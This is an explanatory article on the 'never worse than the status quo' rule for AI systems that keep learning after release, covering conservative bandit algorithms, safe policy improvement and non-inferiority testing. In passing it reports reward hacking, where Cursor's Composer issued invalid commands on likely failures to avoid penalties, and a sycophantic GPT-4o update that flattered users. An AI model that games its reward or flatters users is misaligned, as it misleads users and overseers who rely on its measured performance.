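# "Never worse than the status quo" as a deployment rule for AI systems that keep learning

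## What does the rule require, and of which AI systems?

"Never worse than the status quo" is a proposed safety rule for AI systems that go on changing after release. Some of these systems try out new actions and keep the ones that work. For others, the makers retrain the model on records of how people used it. The rule allows both on one condition: the system must perform no worse than a baseline, meaning the practice, policy or model version that it must not fall below. (A policy, in this literature, is any rule that says which action to take in each situation.)

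Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend treatments for one illness, and existing practice succeeds in 80% of cases. The system records whether each patient recovers and adjusts its later recommendations. In time it might find a treatment that works for 90% of patients. While searching, it will probably recommend some that work for 60% or fewer, and patients will receive them. The rule aims to get the better treatment while limiting the harm to patients as the system learns.

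### Which systems learn in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, drew the usual distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm gives the same result every time it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so the same patient record might produce one recommendation in March and another in June. The FDA also separated learning, when the algorithm works out a change, from updating, when the changed version goes into use. Anyone who wants to test a change before it reaches people has to do so between these two steps.

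The hospital could therefore keep its model locked, or retrain it every month on the accumulated results and swap in the new version after a test. It could also let the model adjust itself after each patient, but then there would be no separate version to test before use. Online learning means changing a model or policy using data that arrive while it is in use, so it covers both the monthly and the patient-by-patient updates.

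The learning system at the hospital in the example would be unusual on the market in 2026, because most medical AI models are still locked. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA had cleared or authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and that makers generally lock them after authorization. The FDA now also lets a maker get a list of later changes approved in advance, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). China does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* argues that European device law has no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms, and that this gap may lead makers to freeze their models.

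Clinical trials come closer to it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes three phone-based programs whose algorithms kept learning from participants during the trial. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. Oralytics decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing, and MiWaves does the same for people trying to cut down on cannabis. If any of these programs makes a bad decision, a participant gets an unhelpful message or misses a helpful one, which is much less serious than a failed treatment.

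The systems that learn fastest are in commercial software. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab on which suggestions people accept. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes a similar process for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out coding tasks. The company releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Each version must pass an update gate, a set of tests for significant regressions, before it replaces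 the one in use.

Meta works more slowly on the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Meta ran a week-long A/B test on each of those eight, assigning users at random to the current model or the new one. Seven of the eight did better than the current model.

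Advertising and recommendation systems are at the other extreme. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, updates the parameters (the numbers that a model learns) of its advertising system in real time. The system serves more than 400 million users. *Memory Layer* (2026) reports cutting the delay between training and live recommendations from around five minutes to around 20 seconds. No person can review a change in 20 seconds, so any gate at that speed has to be automatic.

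A model whose parameters never change can still give different answers if it looks things up in a source that changes. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* criticizes the distinction between locked and adaptive systems for missing this kind of model.

### How learning makes a system worse

The most direct cause is experiment. If the hospital system only ever recommends the treatment with the best record, it learns nothing about the others, so it has to try some of them. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) observes that standard learning algorithms experiment "wildly" at first, when they have the least data. Cursor's method for Tab depends on letting the model behave partly at random and then reinforcing what worked. At Kuaishou, exploring in the live system can noticeably reduce performance. *Generative Recommendation for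 Large-Scale Advertising* describes avoiding some of that loss by having a second model estimate the value of ads that no user has seen.

Harm from noise is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital system tries a treatment on ten patients and adopts it if at least nine recover. A treatment with a true success rate of 70%, clearly worse than existing practice, will pass that test about 15% of the time. If the system tries a few dozen such treatments, it will very probably adopt at least one.

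Much larger data sets do not remove the problem, as Meta's twelfth version showed. Meta's engineers trained it against a reward model, a second model that estimates which replies people will prefer. On conversations sampled from real users, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. On internal conversations the figure was 43.7%. In the live test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They say training had exploited peculiarities of the reward model's data that did not carry over to people. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning of possible overfitting.

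The case against learning is weaker when the world changes. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) followed models that predicted 28-day survival for COVID-19 patients in 12 New York hospitals. Without updates, the average gap between predicted and actual survival in their main model grew from 0.047 to 0.119 as the pandemic continued. Updating closed most of the gap. But one form of retraining, applied to a model built from decision trees, narrowed the gap while reducing the model's ability to rank survivors above non-survivors, from 0.762 to 0.736 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

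Retraining a model on new data can also erase what it learned from old data, which engineers call forgetting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied this at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years while the earlier ones stayed in operation. A hospital would have the same problem if a surge of one kind of patient far outnumbered the rest in the training data.

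### What "never worse" leaves open

Applying the rule starts with choosing a comparator. For the hospital, it could be existing practice on the day of release, existing practice today, the first version that regulators approved, or last month's version. Meta compared each new model with the one then in use. Afdideh and colleagues instead compare every version with a fixed reference. In their test on sepsis data, the first version caught 72.3% of cases and a later one caught 70.2%. The drop of 2.1 points exceeded the tolerance of 1.5, and their software sent the later version for clinical review. The software then approved the next version at 69.7%, so the tolerance was evidently not the only condition. A fixed reference guards against bio-creep, the gradual decline that can build up when each replacement only has to be acceptable compared with the one before.

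The measure is harder to choose, because a system can hold steady on one measure and get worse on another. Meta's model was built for engagement, and its launch version scored 50.5% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics, against 68.0% for the model it started from. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in offline tests and A/B tests, so by the measures in use it was no worse than the baseline. After release it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that none of the company's deployment tests tracked this behavior, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

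A model can also learn to exploit a gap in the measure. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never counted against it.

People also change how they use the system in response to its performance, which can make the comparison misleading. A user who gets excellent answers starts to ask harder questions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a company may therefore prefer one model when it tests both on the same prompts and the other in an A/B test. In the hospital, doctors who trust the system might refer sicker patients to it, so its success rate would fall even as its advice improved.

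The tolerated loss, written α, is the fraction of the baseline's performance that the system may give up while it learns. With α at 5%, the hospital's floor is 95% of 80%, or 76%. Wu and colleagues use 10% for an invented company that wants to improve its website but needs most of its current revenue to keep operating. Setting α at zero leaves almost no room to try anything whose value is uncertain.

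Even after a floor is agreed, existing practice will sometimes fall below it by chance. If existing practice succeeds with an average of 16 in every 20 patients, about 37% of groups of 20 will have 15 or fewer successes, which is under the 76% floor. A workable rule therefore has to apply to the expected success rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of patients, which nobody observes directly.

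Statisticians instead calculate confidence bounds from the data, using a method that captures the true value between them in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. If a new treatment succeeds in 85 of 100 patients, the 95% bounds are roughly 77% and 91%. The lower bound matters here, and it is above a floor of 76% but below one of 80%.

Medicine has a standard test built on this reasoning, the non-inferiority test. It checks whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin, which is four percentage points in this example. This is stricter than finding no significant difference. With 14 successes in 20 patients, the bounds would be about 48% and 85%. That range includes 80%, so the data would not show that the treatment was worse than existing practice, but it could still be far worse.

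Whoever sets the rule must also choose how much certainty to require. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability still allows, on average, one breach among 20 hospitals that run the system independently.

### Four promises in one phrase

The remaining choice is the period over which performance counts, and it changes the meaning of the rule more than any other. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients, who arrive in random order, with a floor of 76%. "Never worse" could then mean any of the following:

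- In every case: no patient receives a treatment whose expected success for that kind of patient is under 76%.
- In total at every moment: after each patient, expected successes so far come to at least 76% of the patients treated.
- On average by the end: the hospital does that sum once, after patient 1,000.
- For every new version: each version must reach at least 95% of its predecessor's success rate before it goes into use.

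The table applies all four to some possible courses of events.

| What happens | In every case | In total at every moment | On average by the end | For every new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version at 50% treats 100 patients, then one at 90% treats 900 | Broken | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| A version at 90% treats 900 patients, then one at 60% treats 100 | Broken | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| One version succeeds in 82% of cases overall, but in only 55% for one patient in ten | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
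| Four versions treat 250 patients each, at 77%, 74%, 71% and 68% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Kept |

In the first row, the hospital has 50 expected successes after 100 patients, where the floor requires 76, and the running total does not get back to the floor until patient 286. By the end it is 860, compared with the 800 that existing practice would have given. Whether that counts as "never worse" depends on which promise the hospital made. In the second row, a long good run builds up a surplus of successes, and a rule about totals then allows a bad version to do worse than existing practice until the surplus is gone. Wu and colleagues wanted a running total because their imaginary company had bills to pay at every moment. A company can use earlier revenue to cover a later shortfall, but one patient's recovery does not make up for another patient's failed treatment.

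Cursor and Meta test version by version. Microsoft's Personalizer, a service for choosing content that was due for retirement on October 1, 2026, came closer to the case-by-case promise. In its "apprentice mode", the model learned by observing the existing system, and every request returned the default action. While this mode was on, users were not exposed to experiments, but they also got no benefit from the learning.

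Researchers measure that kind of loss as regret, the performance given up compared with a stated alternative, usually the best single choice in hindsight. For the hospital, that choice was the 90% treatment from the first day, which would have given 900 successes. The system in the table's first row broke three promises out of four and has a regret of 40. A hospital that stays with existing practice for all 1,000 patients keeps every promise but has a regret of 100.

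## How can a system try new actions without falling below the baseline?

The hospital faces what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, named after an old slang term for slot machines. A gambler has a row of machines that pay out at different rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Similarly, a system picks one action in each round and observes only that action's reward. Clinical trials that shift patients toward the better treatment as results arrive have the same structure.

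A common solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which calculates confidence bounds for each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest upper bound. An action can have a high upper bound because it has done well or because the system has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to try it again. Over n rounds, regret grows roughly with the square root of n, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. But untried actions have the widest bounds, so UCB starts by trying every action, including ones that turn out to be terrible.

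### A budget for experiments

Wu and colleagues added the promise "in total at every moment" to this problem as a constraint. After every round t, the total expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per round. With the hospital's μ₀ of 0.8 and α of 5%, this gives the floor of 76%.

The budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this floor. Each patient who receives existing practice adds 0.8 expected successes while the floor rises by 0.76, so the budget grows by 0.04. A patient who receives a treatment that never works adds no successes, so the budget falls by 0.76. It takes 19 patients on existing practice to build up that much, so the hospital can try an unknown treatment on its 20th patient at the earliest.

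In general, the system must use the baseline for (1 − α)/α rounds before it can try an action whose reward might be zero. That is 9 rounds if α is 10% and 99 if α is 1%, however good or bad the baseline is. If α is zero, as "never worse than the status quo" literally requires, the budget never grows and the system can never learn by trying such an action.

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues designed, Conservative UCB, goes through four steps in each round:

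1. It calculates a lower and an upper confidence bound for the average reward of each new action.
2. It proposes the action with the highest upper bound, as ordinary UCB would.
3. It works out how low the budget could plausibly be if it took that action. To do this it counts baseline rounds at μ₀, counts every use of a new action (including the proposed one) at that action's lower bound, and subtracts the floor.
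4. If the result is zero or more, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it uses the baseline, and the budget grows by αμ₀.

The algorithm recalculates the third step with the latest bounds each time, so if a treatment turns out well, it counts that treatment's earlier uses as smaller losses than before.

This can take a long time. Suppose the hospital has one new treatment, which works nine times in ten, and accepts a 5% chance that its bounds are wrong. With the simplest formula in the paper, the lower bound on the treatment's success rate stays at zero for the first 33 patients. Before trying it on a 34th, the hospital must have given 646 patients existing practice. But that formula allows for rewards much noisier than a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery. For yes-or-no outcomes, the bounds can be half as wide. With the same treatment and tolerated loss, the lower bound then rises above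 zero after five patients, by which time 95 have received existing practice.

The guarantee requires each action to have a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, with random noise of limited size around it. If patients or treatments change over time, the proof no longer applies. The basic version also assumes the baseline's average reward is known, although a modified version estimates it with little loss in performance. Under these conditions, the constraint holds in every round with a probability that the user sets in advance.

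### What the constraint costs

With K new actions and n rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀), where L is a factor that grows very slowly with n. The bound for ordinary UCB also has the first term, so the second comes from the constraint. For the hospital, 1/(αμ₀) is 25, and halving the tolerated loss would double it. The second term hardly grows with n, so the regret it adds per patient shrinks the longer the system runs.

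No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues proved that any method that satisfies the constraint must, in some environment, have regret at least on the order of √(Kn) or K/(αμ₀), whichever is larger. Apart from constants, a better algorithm could therefore reduce the worst-case regret by at most the factor L.

Alternatively, the hospital could stay with existing practice until it had built up enough budget to cover the worst losses that ordinary UCB might cause, and then run UCB without restriction. This also satisfies the constraint, but in the worst case it multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or about 25 for the hospital, instead of adding a term. Conservative UCB does better because it starts experimenting as soon as it has built up some budget, and what it learns reduces the losses from later experiments.

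Staying above the baseline sacrifices the least reward when the baseline is already close to the best action and most alternatives are clearly worse, but that is also when the system has the least to learn. It discards the worse alternatives quickly and loses little in the rounds it spends on the baseline.

Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with an average reward of 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α at 10%, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. They also ran Unbalanced MOSS, which meets the floor only at the end of the period. It had significantly lower regret because it could explore early, but it fell below the floor in early rounds. Requiring a system to meet the floor only on average by the end can therefore allow much lower regret in practice, even though the worst-case lower bound is the same for both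 requirements.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests the idea in systems that learn only which of two options someone prefers, as when a chatbot shows a user two replies. The simulations ran for 10,000 rounds on each of 50 problems and tracked a safety ratio, which measures performance against the baseline. One conservative algorithm's ratio never fell below 0.991, and its regret was 1.39 times that of its unconstrained counterpart. Staying with the baseline throughout was 3.5 times worse than the conservative algorithm. In a test of another pair of algorithms, the unconstrained one started at 0.862 and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds. The conservative one never fell below that level, but it had 2.69 times the regret. On these problems, the constraint sometimes added a lot of regret, but always less than staying with the baseline did.

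### Why these algorithms are more cautious than they need to be

Much of the performance lost to the baseline constraint comes from how an algorithm checks it. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB. The real algorithm, which has to estimate the budget from lower bounds, did much worse. It stays with the baseline for a very long time because it rates every action it has tried as low as the data allow.

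Garcelon and colleagues changed the original algorithm in two ways. First, their version puts a single confidence bound on the total reward so far, whereas the original adds up a pessimistic estimate for each action. The single bound is usually tighter because chance errors in individual rounds partly cancel in a total. Second, when the most promising action is too risky, their version searches for the most promising one that the budget allows, instead of returning straight to the baseline as the original does.

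The simulations covered 70 problems with ten actions and a tolerated loss of 5%, and the reported results are for the problem where the new method had the smallest advantage. On that problem, the tighter bound reduced regret by 43%, and the two changes together reduced it by more than 51%. In a test built from 19,181 people's ratings of 40 jokes, where the system had to learn a new user's taste, the improved algorithm had less than half the regret of the earlier one. Its worst-case guarantee is no better than the earlier algorithm's.

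They also argue that checking after every round is often stricter than necessary. If a manager reviews performance every few days, for example, the system could take some risks and make up the loss before the next review. In their simulations, regret approached that of the unconstrained algorithm as the checks became rarer. This works only if the system knows roughly when the next check will come. If a check could come at any time, the system has to meet the floor in every round.

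Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, go further and drop the lower bounds from the check. Their algorithm adds up the rewards the system has received and tries a new action only if the total would stay above the floor even with a reward of zero. The hospital would again wait for 19 patients. If the 20th recovered on the new treatment, the hospital could try it again at once, and would have to wait for another 19 patients only after a failure. In simulations with up to 144 actions, this method used the baseline less than Conservative UCB did and had lower regret.

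Du and colleagues guarantee the floor with certainty, while the other methods guarantee it only with high probability. But they assume that the baseline's reward is a known constant, like interest on a bank deposit, or at least always exceeds a known positive minimum. Existing hospital practice does not meet this assumption, because any single patient may fail to recover.

The baseline's performance may also be uncertain. Suppose the hospital does not know how sick this month's patients are. If it calculates separate bounds, it will judge the new treatment as if the patients were very sick and existing practice as if they were fairly healthy, though both cannot be true of the same patients. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids counting the same error twice by bounding the difference between the new option and the baseline.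 In simulations, this greatly reduced how often the system had to fall back on the baseline.

### Stricter promises

A hospital that succeeded in exactly 76% of cases forever would satisfy the constraint of Wu and colleagues, but it would fall further behind existing practice with every patient. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) discusses a stricter alternative, which limits the total shortfall to a fixed amount. The hospital might promise never to fall more than ten expected successes behind existing practice, however many patients it treats.

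If the baseline always takes the same action, a system that promises never to fall below it can, in the worst case, keep earning a fixed amount less per round than it would have with a better action that it could have found. It can avoid this if it sees what every action would have earned, as an investor can look up the price of shares they did not buy. A hospital lacks this information because it cannot observe how a patient would have done on another treatment.

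A system can also avoid the loss from trying new actions if the baseline already varies its actions. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues, who kept the expected shortfall constant by assuming that the baseline takes every action with some positive probability. If existing practice already sends one patient in 50 to each alternative, the hospital can learn from those patients without doing worse than existing practice.

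Another strict version does not let gains from earlier rounds make up for a shortfall in a later one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to reach (1 − α) times the baseline's, which is close to the promise "in every case". Under this rule, a hospital could never give a patient an entirely unknown treatment, because it would have no evidence that the treatment reached the required 76%.

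The rule does leave room for learning when actions vary by degree and the reward changes in proportion. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), the algorithm takes the baseline action and mixes in a small random change, whose size depends on how much damage the worst possible change could do. If the baseline earns 0.8, the worst random action would score −1 and α is 5%, the random part can make up about 2% of the action. By trying many such changes, the system learns which direction is better and can then move further that way. This method might suit a drug dose if the effect is close to proportional over the range in question, but it would not suit a choice between surgery and medication, which doesn't vary by degree.

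### When actions have lasting effects

In a bandit problem, each round starts afresh, so a bad choice affects only one reward, and going back to the baseline rebuilds the budget immediately. Reinforcement learning also deals with problems in which an action changes the situation the system faces next. In those problems, going back to the baseline is a less reliable way to recover.

If a shop tries ordering less stock, runs out, and returns to its usual policy, it will earn less for some time than if it had never changed, because the shelves are empty. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gives the first analysis of conservative exploration in this setting, where actions affect later earnings. Much of the work went into deciding how to define the constraint.

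The most literal version of the rule would compare the rewards that the system receives with those that the baseline would have received. No algorithm can guarantee that the system will pass this test, since even the best possible policy may have bad luck. Allowing for luck would mean adding slack that grows with the square root of time, so the guarantee would get steadily weaker. Comparing the policies' long-run averages also fails, because it ignores the losses just after a switch, such as those from the empty shelves. Garcelon and colleagues instead use expected reward. The sequence of policies that the system actually chose must have an expected total reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's, from the same starting point.

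The algorithm follows one policy for a stretch of steps before it reconsiders. Before each stretch, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the proposed policy's long-run reward and subtracts an allowance for the reward that switching policies might lose. It also has to assume how long the stretch might last, so it limits each stretch to at most one step longer than the previous one. If the total reward could fall below the floor, it uses the baseline for that stretch.

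The proof assumes that the system can get from any situation to any other, whatever policy it follows, so no mistake is permanent. That is reasonable for managing a stockroom, where the system can always reorder, but a patient on a long course of treatment may never recover from one bad dose.

Even with this assumption, the system may need the baseline for a number of steps that grows with the square root of T, the total number of steps, while in the bandit problem the number hardly grows. The total regret still grows at the same rate as without the constraint. The problem is easier when the process restarts after a fixed number of steps, as it would if the hospital counted each patient's course of treatment as a separate episode. The number of episodes on the baseline then grows only logarithmically. But the guarantee again applies to the total across patients rather than to each patient.

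In a simulated stockroom with space for six items, the baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. The constrained algorithm met the floor throughout the first 15,000 steps at every tolerated loss tested. The unconstrained algorithm fell below the floor a significant share of the time, most often when the tolerated loss was small.

### Testing a new policy on the baseline's records

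In the methods described so far, the system learns about an action by taking it. If existing practice already varies, the hospital can learn a good deal about an action from its own records before the system tries it.

Suppose a hospital, under its existing practice, has given treatment A to 800 patients, of whom 624 recovered, and treatment B to 200, of whom 176 recovered, for an overall recovery rate of 80%. A proposed policy would give A to 40% of patients and B to 60%. To estimate the policy's recovery rate, the hospital can reweight its records, a method called importance weighting. Each A patient counts as half a patient because the new policy would use A half as often, and each B patient counts as three because it would use B three times as often. The weighted recoveries come to 312 + 528 = 840 out of 1,000, or 84%.

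The estimate is less certain than one from 1,000 equally weighted records, because 200 patients now carry most of the weight. The 95% lower confidence bound on the improvement is about −0.8 percentage points, so the hospital cannot rule out that the new policy is slightly worse than existing practice. With the same success rates in 2,000 records, the bound would be about +0.6 points and the policy would pass. Tolerating some loss makes the test easier to pass. If the new policy only had to reach 95% of the existing success rate, the original 1,000 records would be enough.

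In an approach called safe policy improvement, the system replaces the baseline only if the data show, with high confidence, that the new policy is better. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used a statistical test to choose between the baseline and a learned policy. They kept the test data separate from the data used to produce the learned policy, as later methods also do. Otherwise a policy could pass because it happened to do well on the same data that led the system to choose it.

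Such a test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so a policy that is clearly better for most patients can fail because it guesses for the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a policy leave some cases to the baseline. The method uses part of the training data to find the policy that looks best and others that look nearly as good. Where these policies disagree about a patient, the evidence is weak, so the new policy can abstain and defer to existing practice. The method produces several candidates that abstain at different rates and tests each on fresh data, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. If none passes, the baseline stays in place.

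Sawarni and colleagues' method chose a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time in more than 2,000 simulated repetitions with a 5% significance level. With 500 records or fewer, a simpler method that tests only the best-looking policy did better. With 1,000 records or more, Sawarni and colleagues' method found improvements more often than the alternatives, including two versions of the 2015 method, and its improvements were larger on average.

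The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the records. First, under existing practice, every kind of patient must have had some minimum probability of receiving each treatment. If patients over 80 never received B, the records contain no evidence about how B works for them. Second, the records must contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors tended to choose B for patients who looked stronger but didn't record how strong they looked, B would seem better than it is, and more data would only make the hospital more confident in the mistake. Assigning treatments at random removes this second problem, but it requires experimenting on some patients.

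A shop that knows what its customers wanted can do better than reweighting, because it can calculate what any ordering rule would have cost. In *InvEvolve* (2026), by Huang, Lin and colleagues, a language model writes stock-ordering rules as computer code. The system replays each rule on past demand and adopts it only if a confidence bound shows that it beats the baseline. The rules had win rates of 83% on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data against standard ordering policies. The guarantee assumes that results on past demand carry over to future demand, which is a strong assumption when demand shifts.

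### Limiting how far a new policy can move

A test can reject a new policy that would have been acceptable in a milder form. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the baseline's data to decide how much of the change to allow. It limits a specific harm, such as the share of a chatbot's medical claims that are false, instead of measuring total reward. The user sets the risk limit, and the baseline must already be within it.

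The method caps how much more often the new policy can take an action than the baseline does. Suppose existing practice gives treatment A to 79% of patients, B to 20% and C to 1%, while the new policy would give them to 20%, 50% and 30%. If the cap is three times the baseline share, C is cut to 3%, while A and B are within their caps and don't change. After the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%, the policy gives A to about 27% of patients, B to 68% and C to 4%. It makes most of the proposed move from A to B, for which the records contain some evidence, but very little of the move to C, for which they contain almost none. A very low cap reproduces the baseline exactly, and a very high one leaves the new policy unchanged.

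The method chooses the cap by starting low and raising it step by step. At each step it reweights the past data to estimate the harm that the capped policy would cause, treating the next case as the worst possible. It stops at the last cap before the estimate exceeds the limit. The search moves upward in order because picking the highest cap that looked safe would favor caps whose risk the data happened to understate.

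The method guarantees that expected harm stays within the limit plus a small extra amount, which depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one past case were different. The proof assumes that harm has a known maximum, that every policy gives some probability to the same set of actions, and that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. It also relies on exact weights, which take too long to calculate in practice, so the experiments used approximations.

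Prinster and colleagues tried the method on three data sets where a system chooses which examples to learn from, with a risk limit of 20%. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the limit while prediction errors fell, in some cases below those of the uncontrolled system. In another experiment, a small language model designed sequences in a task meant to resemble designing biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its designs soon broke the rules of the task. Moderate control, with a risk limit above 60%, slightly improved the best results, apparently because the system wasted fewer attempts. A limit that high is sensible when a failed design wastes one computer evaluation, but we can infer little from this result about settings where each failure hurts someone.

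The guarantee also holds only on average, over cases and over the past data that the system happened to have. A hundred hospitals could meet a 5% limit on average while 40 of them exceeded it. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee, that in each round the chosen policy has only a small probability of exceeding the limit. Their method estimates the harm from every candidate policy, then simulates how much the worst of these estimates might understate the harm. It adds that margin to every estimate and considers only the policies that still fall within the limit. If none do, it uses a fallback policy that the user already knows to be safe.

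They tested the difference on answers to medical questions, using 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method kept false claims within the limit reliably enough to meet the stronger guarantee, but a method from the earlier paper that controls average risk did not. In a simulated breast cancer task, they set a limit of 4% on missed cancers and accepted a 10% chance of exceeding it. The system began with 50 records and gained 20 per round. Over 500 runs, the new method met the target and had the lowest risk of those compared.

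The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest because it is asymptotic. The probability of exceeding the limit is sure to settle at or below the chosen level only as the number of rounds grows to infinity. The proof gives no bound on that probability for the first rounds, when the system has the least data and is most likely to be wrong. It also assumes a fixed, finite list of candidate policies, a minimum probability for every action, cases that arrive independently from an unchanging population, and data-collecting policies that stabilize over time.

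## How should an updated model be compared with earlier versions?

A company that retrains a whole model has to decide whether the new version should replace the one in use. Drug regulators have faced a similar decision for decades. When a good treatment for a serious disease already exists, giving trial patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the standard one. If the new drug is cheaper, safer or easier to take, it does not have to be better at treating the disease, only not much less effective, and researchers check this with a non-inferiority trial.

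### How drug trials set the margin

The trial produces a confidence interval for the difference between the two drugs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expects the 95% interval to exclude any shortfall beyond the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that the test allows. In its guideline, the agency asks for both clinical and statistical reasons for the margin and offers no rule that fits every disease.

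The statistical reasons come from older trials that compared the standard drug with a placebo. If the standard drug cures ten more patients in 100 than a placebo does, a margin of ten points would let a useless drug pass. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, works through a real case, a trial of the blood thinner bivalirudin in nearly 6,000 patients having a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The trial counted deaths, heart attacks and urgent repeat procedures within 30 days. A margin for it can be worked out in four steps:

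1. In two earlier trials, the odds of a bad outcome were 1.82 times as high without the standard drug as with it. The 95% interval ran from 1.40 to 2.32.
2. A method from the FDA takes the low end, 1.40, as a cautious estimate of the standard drug's benefit. The caution allows for chance, and for the possibility that the old trials no longer apply.
3. The new drug should keep at least half of that benefit. Fleming puts the halfway point between 1 and 1.40, on a logarithmic scale, at 1.19.
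4. Doctors then judge whether a 19% increase in the odds is acceptable, given the drug's other effects. For every 100 patients, bivalirudin caused about 1.7 fewer major bleeds, but a 19% increase would mean about 1.25 more heart attacks.

In the trial, the odds of a bad outcome were 1.09 times as high with bivalirudin, with an upper confidence bound of 1.32. Because that bound is above 1.19, the trial did not establish non-inferiority by this standard.

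Each step leaves room for self-serving choices. In a lung cancer trial that Fleming describes, the sponsor estimated the standard drug's benefit from only one of four available comparisons, leaving out five-sixths of the patients. There may have been scientific reasons for this, but Fleming also suggests the sponsor may have known that the full data would make its new drug look much less impressive. An AI company faces the same temptation when it chooses which past test results to base its margin on.

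The calculation also assumes that the standard drug still works as well as it did in the old trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. If bacteria have become resistant to the standard antibiotic, a new antibiotic could match it without working at all. Similarly, if a hospital changes how it records symptoms and its diagnostic model stops working, a new version that doesn't work either could pass a comparison with the old one.

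Fleming points out an inconsistency in generous margins. If doctors would welcome a three-point improvement in the cure rate as an important advance, it is hard to see why they should accept a possible loss of ten points.

### How small losses add up

Passing a non-inferiority test does not show that a drug is as good as the standard one. Fleming illustrates this with a trial of the painkiller celecoxib, designed to rule out a 33% increase in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. With about twice as many of these events, the same trial could have shown that celecoxib was both non-inferior and worse, because the increase in risk would have been real but smaller than the 33% margin.

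Large data sets therefore do not prevent bio-creep. Suppose each new version of the hospital's system is truly one point worse than the last, and the hospital tests every version on 20,000 patients with a margin of four points. Nearly every version will pass, because a sample that large is enough to establish that the loss is under four points. After ten replacements, the success rate will have fallen from 80% to 70%.

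The decline can be much steeper under the promise "for every new version", which only requires each version to reach 95% of its predecessor's success rate. If each version only just meets this, ten replacements reduce the hospital's success rate from 80% to 80% × 0.95¹⁰, or about 48%. Even if each version keeps 99% of its predecessor's rate, the hospital's rate falls to about 72%.

Small trials add to the problem because a worse product can pass by luck. Fleming considers an antibiotic trial with 300 patients, a standard cure rate of 80% and a margin of 15 points. A drug that is truly ten points worse, which means 50% more treatment failures, still has an 18% chance of passing, so a company would need five or six attempts on average to get such a drug through. Few companies could afford that many drug trials, but a software company can submit another version a month later.

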